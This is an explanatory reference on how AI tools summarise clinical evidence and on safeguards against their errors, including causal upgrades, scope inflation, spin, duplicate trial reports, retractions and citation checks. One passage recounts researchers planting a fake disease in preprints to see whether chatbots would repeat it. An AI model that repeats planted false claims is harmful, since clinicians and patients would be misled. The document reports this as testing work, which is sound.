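# Safeguards for AI Summaries of Medical Research in Clinical Practice

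## How AI is used to summarise clinical evidence, and two errors it can make

In evidence-based practice, clinicians choose treatments by combining the best available research with their own expertise and the patient's wishes. The idea took hold in the early 1990s as a reaction against decisions based on habit or the authority of senior doctors. It depends heavily on summaries, because clinicians who see patients all day can't read every study on a condition such as diabetes. Specialists read, judge and condense the studies, and clinicians act on the condensed version.

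AI systems now do some of the work of condensing clinical evidence. Researchers use them to sort and summarise studies, clinicians ask them questions between appointments, and some panels that write treatment guidelines have begun to use them. Their best-known error is inventing studies, but two less obvious errors can do as much harm. A summary can present an association as a cause, or apply a finding about one group of patients to everyone.

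### From a study to the bedside

A single study rarely settles a question, because it may be small or flawed, or its result may be due to chance. Researchers therefore carry out systematic reviews, in which they collect all the studies they can find on one question and combine the results using methods they state in advance. The systematic review is the main kind of evidence synthesis, which is any research that combines the results of many studies by stated methods.

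Reviewers frame their question in four parts (PICO): population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For example, they might ask whether, in adults with mild asthma (population), a daily steroid inhaler (intervention) prevents severe attacks (outcome) better than an inhaler used only for symptoms (comparator). "Do steroid inhalers work?" is too vague for them to answer. Findings have the same four parts, and a sentence that omits one is usually broader than what the study found.

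Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, set out the usual steps of a review. The team writes a protocol and searches bibliographic databases, trial registers and unpublished sources. At least two people independently pick the eligible studies, first from titles and abstracts and then from the full papers. At least two people also extract the data and judge each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or conduct that could skew the result. The team then combines the results. In the 2,271 evidence syntheses that Scotti and colleagues examined, teams screened an average of 5,772 records each. A review typically takes more than 67 weeks and can cost about $141,000, according to figures that Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026) cite in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted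 SLRS*. The findings can be out of date by the time the review is published. Most of AI's appeal in this work is the prospect of reducing the workload, time and cost.

A good review also rates the certainty of its evidence, which is how confident one can be in an estimated effect. The usual system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels from very low to high. Reviewers lower the rating when the studies have serious flaws, disagree or are too small to give a precise answer. They also lower it for indirectness, a mismatch between the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies and those in the question.

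A guideline panel, made up mostly of clinicians and methods specialists and often including patients, then weighs the benefits in the review against harms, costs and what patients care about, and writes recommendations. A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients should have the treatment, while a conditional one depends more on the circumstances. *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes the GIN-McMaster checklist as the de facto standard for making guidelines. The checklist divides this long process into 18 steps, from budgeting to updating.

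The clinician comes last and must decide whether the recommendation fits a particular patient. By then, a dozen-page paper has been reduced to a row in a review's table, then to a line in a guideline, then to a sentence in a consultation. A person or a machine can omit qualifications at each step.

### What trials and observational studies can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. With enough patients, this makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If one group then has clearly fewer heart attacks, and the trial had no serious flaws, the treatment is the likely cause. But the result applies most directly to people like those who took part, and trials often leave out the very old, pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

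An observational study records who received a treatment without assigning it. A cohort study, one common form, follows groups of people over time and records what happens to them. Observational studies can be far larger and longer than trials. They can detect rare harms, include patients whom trials exclude, and examine exposures that researchers could not ethically assign, such as smoking.

The weakness of cohort studies is confounding, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. For example, people who take vitamin pills may also smoke less and exercise more, which would give them healthier hearts even if the pills did nothing. Researchers can adjust their statistics for the differences they have measured, but others may remain. A cohort study therefore most directly shows an association, and further argument is needed to conclude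 that the treatment caused the outcome. For this reason, under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low, and reviewers move the rating up or down from there.

### Language models and retrieval

Most of the AI in the news is some form of large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and write answers and summaries. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 survey of 222 studies by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, explains that LLMs use a design called the transformer, which computes how much each word in a passage matters to the others. The model produces its answer in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text before it.

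Older machine-learning tools for research learn from examples to sort documents or label parts of them, but unlike LLMs, they don't write prose. Harasgama and colleagues counted 65 tools of various kinds and found that both older tools and LLMs do a good deal of screening and data extraction, while only LLMs do any of the writing. The two errors above therefore apply differently to sorting tools, which can miss a relevant study but cannot reword one.

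An LLM on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date. Many medical tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model writes a reply, usually with citations. According to *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, giving a model guideline text in this way makes its output easier to verify and reduces hallucinations (statements that the model makes up). But the model still writes the reply in its own words, and nothing in the design ensures that it keeps the qualifications in the passages.

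### AI in systematic reviews

AI tools work first on the records found by database searches, often thousands of them, and later on the full papers. In screening, people label a first batch of titles and abstracts as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns from those labels, moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list, and reorders the list as more labels come in. The team either reads the whole list or stops by a rule, such as after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. In data extraction, an LLM reads a paper and fills in a table with details such as the number of patients, the treatment and the outcomes. The review team relies on this output first. Guideline panels and the agencies that decide which drugs a health system will pay for rely on it later, and they may never learn which cells of the table a machine filled in.

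So far, health reviewers have used AI mostly to screen titles and abstracts. Abogunrin and colleagues found 111 health reviews that reported using AI, with 134 separate uses among them. Of those uses, 88 were for screening and 21 were for data extraction, the next most common task. None of the tools worked entirely on its own.

The most reliable figure for how often evidence reviews use AI comes from Scotti and colleagues, who checked reviews from Cochrane, the international organisation best known for systematic reviews of health care, and from two similar bodies in social policy and the environment. Of the 214 reviews from 2024, 26 (12.1%) explicitly reported using machine learning, up from none in 2017. This is probably an undercount, because another 79 reviews used software with optional machine-learning features but did not say whether they had used them.

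Other counts of AI use vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. *Niche or Common Practice?* (Fotovvat, Koutentaki and colleagues) found that 19 of Cochrane's 24 plans for cancer reviews from 2025 named a platform with AI features, though the review teams may not have used those features. *Reporting AI-Assisted Methods in PROSPERO-Registered Oncology SLR Protocols* (Fotovvat, Fox and colleagues) searched a public register of review plans and found AI mentioned in fewer than 1% of the cancer entries from 2020 to 2025. Teams register those plans before they do the work, and many may not mention their software.

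Counts of screening tools leave out the use of AI to write up reviews. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews whose authors had signed a statement disclosing AI use. In 173 of them (92%), the authors said they had used the tools solely for writing up, such as proofreading or improving the flow of the text. Only two gave the prompts they had used. Such edits are often harmless, but replacing "was associated with a lower rate of" with "reduced" to make a sentence smoother can change a review's conclusion from an association to a causal effect.

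### AI that answers clinicians' questions

Here a clinician asks a question, often about a particular patient, such as which blood thinner to give someone with failing kidneys. The tool searches a collection of papers and guidelines and returns a few paragraphs with citations. The clinician may rely on this answer minutes later to write a prescription. With a review, a team of authors, and usually editors and referees, come between the software and the patient, but here the busy clinician is the only reader.

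Physicians' use of AI to summarise research has also grown quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of US physicians said they used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. It was the most common of the 17 uses listed in the survey, ahead of writing notes and billing codes. The 2026 figure is based on self-reports from 1,342 physicians in January and February 2026, and those who choose to answer a survey on AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

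Some of these tools draw on the broad medical literature. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for physicians, handled 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026 by the company's own count, according to a New York Times report that Currier (2026) reposted in *Have a Thorny Medical Question?*. Other tools use only one publisher's material. *AI and Guidelines*, a webinar from the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS), describes the Guideline Assistant that the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) launched in 2025, which answers only from ASCO's own content and links each answer to its source. A closed collection like ASCO's keeps out weak or irrelevant sources, but the tool may still paraphrase good sources inaccurately.

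### AI in guideline drafting

Guideline groups give AI tools material such as published studies and records of what patients ask about online. The tools produce candidate PICO questions, lists of outcomes that might matter to patients, evidence summaries and, in some experiments, draft recommendations. The panel relies on this output, and every clinician who follows the guideline relies on it indirectly, so an error here can affect more people than an error in any other use.

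The ARIA (Allergic Rhinitis and its Impact on Asthma) guidelines cover hay fever and related conditions. Marques-Cruz and colleagues report that the ARIA team used AI to generate questions and outcomes and to support the search for evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* reports that the panel had not initially thought of 6 of the 39 questions it finally prioritised. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* describes an experiment at a later stage of guideline development, comparing recommendations that an LLM drafted from a fixed set of evidence with those of the expert panel.

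The uptake of AI in guideline development is harder to measure than its uptake for reviews or clinicians' questions. *AI in Guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), reports on a 2026 workshop of about 70 guideline developers, researchers and partner organisations. Participants recognised that AI was already used in parts of guideline work, particularly for repetitive and administrative jobs such as taking minutes, removing duplicate records and summarising, but the report doesn't give the proportion of groups that use it. The ARIA figure of 6 questions in 39 measures AI's contribution to one guideline, so it can't show how many guidelines use AI.

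Gordon Guyatt, who coined the term "evidence-based medicine", reviewed the prospects for AI in reviews and guidelines in *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026). He judged that the promise was clear but that no tool was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. Together with the survey of physicians, his verdict indicates that clinicians have taken up AI summaries of research faster than the people who produce research summaries have.

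### An invented example: drug X

The following case is invented. There is no drug X and no such study.

Suppose researchers follow 10,000 women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes, 5,000 who take drug X and 5,000 who do not. The women and their doctors, not the researchers, decide who takes the drug, so this is a cohort study. Over five years, 200 of the users (4%) and 300 of the non-users (6%) have a heart attack. A clinician asks an AI tool about the drug and gets back one sentence, with a citation to the study: "Drug X cuts heart attacks by a third."

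The arithmetic is right. Four per cent is two-thirds of 6%, so the rate among users was a third lower. The tool could also have given the gap as 2 percentage points, or 20 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 women over five years, which sounds much less impressive. This is a difference in presentation, and the tool's wording is common.

"Cuts" means that the drug reduced the number of heart attacks, but the study reports only that users had fewer of them. This error is a causal upgrade, in which a summary states a cause where the source reports only an association. Users could have fewer heart attacks even if the drug did nothing. Suppose that women with kidney disease have a 10% risk of a heart attack over five years, that other women have a 2% risk, and that doctors tend to avoid prescribing drug X to women with kidney disease. As a result, a quarter of users have kidney disease, compared with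 half of non-users.

- Among the users, 1,250 women at 10% and 3,750 at 2% give 125 + 75 = 200 heart attacks.
- Among the non-users, 2,500 women at 10% and 2,500 at 2% give 250 + 50 = 300.

Those numbers match the study's totals exactly, even though they come from a useless drug. The same totals would also fit a drug that works, so they aren't enough to determine whether drug X does.

The sentence "Drug X cuts heart attacks" also leaves out who was studied. All the participants were women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes, but a reader could reasonably apply the sentence to a 75-year-old man without diabetes. This is scope inflation, where a summary applies a finding to a wider population than the source does. It is independent of the causal upgrade. If a flawless randomised trial in the same women had produced the same numbers, "cuts" would be justified, but the sentence would still be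 too broad. "Drug X cuts heart attacks in women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes" gets the population right but still makes an unsupported causal claim.

Neither error is a fabrication, so checking the citation and the figures won't reveal it. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* notes that LLMs have made up numerical values when extracting data from papers, and an invented reference can be caught by looking it up. In the drug X case, though, the study exists, the citation leads to it, and its authors, journal and year all match. The paper also reports the 4% and 6% figures, and the difference between them is a third. Retrieval-augmented generation doesn't prevent these errors, because the tool retrieved the right paper. To find them, a reader has to check how the women came to be taking the drug and who they were, then compare this with the summary's choice of verb and its failure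 to mention which patients were studied.

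## Choosing what the AI reads

In the drug X example, the tool misreported the right paper, but an accurate summary of the wrong paper would also have misled the clinician. The first safeguard is therefore the choice of documents. Someone has to decide whether the model reads full papers or abstracts, and published versions or preprints. They also have to check which papers come from the same trial and whether a journal has withdrawn any of them. A review team can do all of this. A clinician using a chatbot usually can't control what it reads, but can still look up the papers it cites.

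### Models rarely reject a bad source

These choices would matter less if models rejected implausible evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. The team took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each comparing a treatment with an alternative, along with reports of the trials needed to answer them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas, which gave 809 altered items. For each item, the model had to answer whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain with the treatment.

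All nine models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. They chose "uncertain" more often when given the question without the trial reports. They therefore had some relevant information already, but the reports overrode it. Telling the models to be sceptical made little difference. Even with that instruction, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered questions than for the originals.

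The test is artificial, and retrieval-augmented generation is meant to make models follow the supplied documents. The nine models were also mostly small, and newer ones may be less likely to follow implausible documents. But a real flawed paper looks much more plausible than a trial of SIM cards, so it should be harder to detect.

### Abstract or full text

Abstracts are free to read, while many full papers are behind paywalls, so an AI tool may have only the abstract. An abstract has little room for how researchers chose the patients, which differences between groups they adjusted for, or what they think could be wrong with the study. In the drug X case, the abstract might well leave out how many women in each group had kidney disease, the fact that undermines the causal claim.

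Abstracts also tend to be more confident than the papers they introduce. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave full papers to one LLM, GPT-OSS 120B, and had it rate from 1 to 10 the strength of the main claim in each paper's abstract, discussion and conclusions. The papers came from eight journals published by MDPI, with 193 to 2,955 usable papers from each.

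In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually state their doubts. These journals covered health care, agronomy, electronics, molecular science, sustainability and a branch of mathematics. In the health care journal, the claim was strongest in the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were weaker overall and varied little in strength across the three sections.

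Thelwall didn't check the ratings against human judgement, arguing that what matters is how an LLM interprets the text. The study covers one model and one publisher. It rates the wording of papers, not of AI summaries, so it gives a reason to expect overconfident summaries from abstracts but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Spin

Some abstracts contain spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Spin is common when a trial fails to find the benefit its authors hoped for. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual audits have found it in 47–71% of the abstracts of such trials, depending on the field. Authors may leave out or reorder outcomes, use causal language that the data don't support, or extend a result to a different population. The last two are the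 same errors that this reference is about, but when they are already in the abstract, comparing an AI summary with it won't reveal them.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of spin from a trial comparing treatments A and B for advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well). Treatment A might therefore cut the rate of progression by 26% or raise it by 14%. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective as comparator B", with results slightly in its favour. A version rewritten to remove the spin concluded that A was not more effective.

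The team used 30 pairs of cancer abstracts like this one, which other researchers had prepared for an earlier study of human readers. They asked 22 LLMs to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models scored the spun version 3.38 points higher than the neutral one, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study.

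The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three LLMs acting as judges rated the treatment 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the judge, when a summary came from a spun abstract. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so the effect on these readers is unknown.

Many of the models could spot spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, although the average was 67%. But even the models that were good at detecting spin gave inflated ratings when they weren't asked about it. Asking a model to look for spin before judging the benefit cut the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. This instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including in any prompt for summarising trials.

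It is only a partial remedy, though. The same instruction helped less when Yun and colleagues repeated the work with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using an LLM to write the neutral versions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiments used only abstracts, so they don't show how much a full paper would help.

Another approach is to look for one kind of spin at a time, such as outcome switching, in which authors play down the outcome they had planned to measure and emphasise another. Ajdovec and colleagues asked small LLMs whether a trial's planned main outcome matched a reported one. For example, "pain" is not a full match for "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together were right about 90% of 2,496 pairs, but answering "no match" every time would have been right for 79%. Older models trained specifically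 for this task did better in earlier work, so a small general-purpose LLM isn't yet a substitute for comparing the outcomes by eye.

### Preprint or published version

A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before independent experts have reviewed it. Preprints make new findings available months earlier, and many are sound, but their analysis or conclusions may change before publication. If a published version exists, the model should read that one.

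An experiment with a made-up skin condition, bixonimania, shows that little may stop false claims in a preprint from reaching a chatbot's answers. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put two fake studies of it on a preprint server. They also mentioned it in blogs. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the text said the paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. After ruling out more likely causes, chatbots still suggested bixonimania to users who described sore eyes and long hours at a screen. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, which made it look even more credible.

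Neither the chatbots nor the reviewers of that later paper reliably detected even an obvious fake, but one hoax isn't enough to estimate how often weak preprints affect medical answers.

### Several papers from one trial

A preprint and its published version are two reports of one study, and a large trial can produce many more, such as conference abstracts, safety analyses and long-term follow-ups. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, requires reviewers to group these reports so that each study counts once. The other reports are still useful because they may describe methods or harms that the main report omits.

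Suppose a trial assigns 450 patients to a new drug and 450 to a placebo. Within a year, 72 patients on the drug (16%) and 90 on the placebo (20%) relapse. The researchers publish a main report, a safety analysis and a paper on quality of life, each of which gives the relapse figures for all 900 patients. An AI tool treats the papers as three separate trials and combines their results.

| How the trial is counted | Apparent number of patients | Fewer relapses per 100 patients | 95% confidence interval |
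|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 900 | 4 | −1 to 9 |
| Three times | 2,700 | 4 | 1 to 7 |

A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of patients, so counting the trial three times divides the interval's width by about 1.7. The interval then appears to rule out no benefit and slight harm, although the trial's actual data are compatible with either. The estimate stays at 4, so nothing looks wrong, and a panel using GRADE might fail to lower its rating for imprecision. If the pool also contained other trials, the estimate could shift too, because this trial would have three times its proper weight. A tool that does no calculations can make the same mistake by writing that "three trials found fewer relapses".

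LLMs can make this error even when they can tell which papers belong together. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test cases, each with a medical claim, initial evidence and further papers. One concerns the migraine drug erenumab. The initial evidence is the main report of the STRIVE trial, and the further papers are a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two further papers was independent of the initial evidence, it chose the ARISE report every time. In separate runs, they gave it the initial evidence and the later STRIVE analysis and asked how well the evidence supported the claim. It marked the later analysis as independent confirmation every time.

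GPT-5.5 made the same error in all 15 runs across the three original families that tested this point. Because these runs repeated only three cases, they show that the behaviour is consistent but not how common it is. Of the 14 families, only these three and two later ones test the point cleanly. The others mostly test different things, such as whether a trial's patients match the claim.

In the two later families, the researchers also tried labelling each paper with its study and telling the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 4 runs in 5 to none in each family, and it still gave the separate trial proper weight. Two much smaller models still made the error every time. Grouping papers by study in advance is worthwhile, but someone should still check the number of studies reported in the summary.

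### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers because of fraud or serious error, but the papers often remain online and in other people's reviews. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials and recalculated 3,902 of their pooled results without them. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the results, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Results pooled from a few studies were the most vulnerable. The researchers also found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from reviews distorted by the retracted trials.

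AI tools aren't yet a dependable way to avoid relying on retracted research. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. The best performer, ChatGPT 5, got all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools sold for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't get all five right for any paper. In the first two tasks, the tools cited between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. The team also tried OpenEvidence on some of the papers, and it did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions. The sample is small, and paid or newer versions may do better.

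Asking a model that can't search the web whether a paper has been retracted is close to useless. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers, and the models classified 82–88% of them as not retracted. False alarms were very rare, so a "yes" is a reason to look further, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted.

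The models also could not pick out bad papers by reading them. When prompted to check published articles for clear errors in their methods, they flagged most of the articles, including 86–99% of those in a health care journal, which is too many for the warnings to help in choosing sources.

A clean record doesn't prove that a trial is sound either. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* points out that retractions can take years and cover only a small part of flawed research.

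### Checks before any text is generated

These checks need databases and a careful person more than they need AI. They assume that the team has already searched for studies.

1. Get the full text of each study, including any supplementary tables. If only the abstract is available, label it so that the summary can mention this.
2. For each trial, find its entry in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Compare the main outcome planned there with the result that the abstract emphasises.
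3. Search for a published version of every preprint. If there is none, label the paper as a preprint.
4. Group the papers by study, starting with trial registration numbers. If these are missing, Li and colleagues suggest comparing authors, sponsors, hospitals, doses, patient numbers and dates. Papers from one trial don't always share authors or cite each other, so doubtful cases may require an email to the researchers. Give the model the papers with their study labels and the true number of studies.
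5. Look up every paper in PubMed or Crossref, two large databases of publications, for retraction notices and corrections. Cochrane requires its reviewers to examine any that are relevant. Remove retracted studies from the evidence and read the corrections, which may change a key figure.
6. Record the date of the retraction check, and repeat it just before publication and at each update. CRESS, a French research centre, describes a study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals that included retracted studies. In 74% of cases, the review came out before the retraction, so a check at the time would have found nothing.

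## Tracing each claim to a passage in the source

An AI tool can misreport even sound documents, so the next safeguard is to trace each claim in its answer to the words that support it. Most medical tools attach citations for this purpose, but the cited source may not exist, may be about something else, or may not contain the quoted passage. Even a real passage may support only part of the claim.

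A program can check that a cited passage exists in the source and is quoted exactly. A person or another LLM must judge whether the passage is relevant to the claim and supports it, because that depends on meaning.

| Question | Test | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | Look it up in PubMed or Crossref and compare the title, authors, journal and year | A program, with a person for near matches |
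| Is it relevant? | Compare its title and abstract with the claim | A judge |
| Is the quoted passage there? | Search the source for the exact words | A program |
| Does the passage support every part of the claim? | Split the claim into its separate points and look for each one in the passage | A judge |

### Real references and invented ones

A working link is poor evidence that a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 citations (19.9%) it gave in literature reviews on mental health. It supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper, for 33 of the invented citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. The program that checks references therefore has to compare the whole reference with the record it finds.

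A citation to a real paper can also contain errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic recommendations. The model had invented about 7% of them, but only 49% were correct in every detail. The PubMed number was wrong in 37%, more often than any other detail. If a search by number fails, a search by title may still find the paper.

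Invented references seem to be rare in tools that retrieve papers before they answer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. In a smaller comparison, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. Most of ChatGPT-4o's references were vague mentions of guidelines.

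Lotan and colleagues tested whether the references existed and how recent and prominent they were, but not whether they supported OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted papers it had cited correctly. Each answer has about 33 references, so few clinicians will open them all, and a long list of genuine papers may reassure readers who haven't opened any.

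### Real references that don't support the claim

In *Med-V1* (2026), Jin, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions from memory and cite papers by PubMed number. Every number belonged to a real article, but 85.7% of the claims had no support in the article cited. One claim about skin moisturisers cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery. When the researchers asked for ordinary reference styles instead, many references matched no paper. Of those that did, 45–53% failed to support the claim, depending on the style. A small LLM judged support from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have missed some support in the full papers.

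Retrieval makes such gross mismatches less likely, but subtler ones remain. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search component that ranked papers by similarity of meaning and returned a paper on calitoxin, another toxin, to support a claim about chlorotoxin. The team got better citations by first searching for matching words and then ranking the results by meaning.

Wang and colleagues also used two measures now common in this work. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by all their citations taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. If a statement has two citations, and one supports half of it while the other supports none of it, recall is zero because half the statement has no support, and precision is 50%. With GPT-4o, the team's best system reached 85% recall and 84% precision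 on one set of biomedical questions.

Others have found much lower rates of support. SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford University, splits an answer into statements and has an LLM check each one against the cited web pages. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reported that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with retrieval had no support in any source it gave, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For example, one answer included the claim that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but according to the cited source, this assumption lacked support. These were early results, and the developers published SourceCheckup in a journal in 2025.

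*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four LLMs on 500 biomedical questions, with three or five PubMed abstracts per question. Only 27–41% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Giving the models abstracts that experts had picked for each question improved the answers but improved the citations little. Better retrieval alone may therefore not fix the citations, because part of the problem is how the models cite what they have read.

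The 85% and 27% figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, questions, definitions of support and ways of judging it. Ma and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small program trained to classify whether one text follows from another, and the results of such models can differ from doctors' judgments.

### The Johns Hopkins test of quoted passages

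When a summary cites a whole paper or guideline, the reader has to find the relevant lines. One alternative is to make the model quote those lines beside each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested how well 14 LLMs do this, using four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. An LLM wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of the guidelines. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and others asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

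Every model received the same guideline sections for each question, so differences in retrieval couldn't affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim. The researchers then checked the answers in four stages.

1. A program split each answer into sentences, and an LLM picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a citation covered each claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
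3. A program searched the cited section for the quote. It ignored differences in formatting such as capitals and dashes, and accepted an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appeared in the right order.
4. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the question, the claim and its verified quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. The verdict was the majority of three judgements.

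The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all the claims each one made. The last column also includes claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims | With a verbatim quote | Fully supported by quotes | Including evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
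| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

All the models except three small ones could easily copy a passage, but choosing one that supported the whole claim was much harder. Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had at least one verbatim quote. The quotes fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and did not support 2.

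For the partly supported claims that were missing evidence, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections the model had read. It found passages for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims, bringing the total supported to 560 of 658 (85.1%). Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model failing to quote evidence it had read. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both found the extra passages and decided they were sufficient. A program checked only that the words were in the guideline.

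That leaves 98 claims. Thirteen had no verbatim quote, and 31 contained something that neither the quotes nor the later search supported. The other 54 overstated a point in the quote. The search didn't cover overstated claims, because finding more quotes wouldn't correct the exaggeration.

Sentence length explains part of the difference between the models. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and a sentence that makes more points needs more evidence. But the quotes fully supported just 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of fewer than 25 words, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

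The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" instead of a short one, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Some of that rise could be chance, since Claude Opus 5 had scored about 43% in two repeats of the original test. But support improved for nearly every model, and the only drawback was slightly longer quotes.

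*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes another option, a system that splits an answer into single facts, traces each fact to a source document, and corrects the answer where needed. The system improved the answers of small models more than those of large ones.

### Four kinds of shortfall

Zhang and colleagues sorted the claims that their quotes didn't fully support into four kinds. The most common was the unsupported addition, a detail in the claim that isn't in the quote. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote included the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The detail may well be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the quote.

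In the other three kinds, causal upgrade, scope inflation, and strength inflation, the claim exaggerates a point made in the quote. Strength inflation means stating a finding or recommendation more firmly than the source does.

| Shortfall | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Range over 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim gives a starting date that isn't in the quote | 347 | 98 | 87–387 |
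| Strength inflation | "May consider" becomes "should" | 40 | 14 | 6–40 |
| Scope inflation | Advice for people with diabetes becomes advice for everyone | 9 | 9 | 3–12 |
| Causal upgrade | "Is associated with" becomes "causes" | 5 | 1 | 0–5 |

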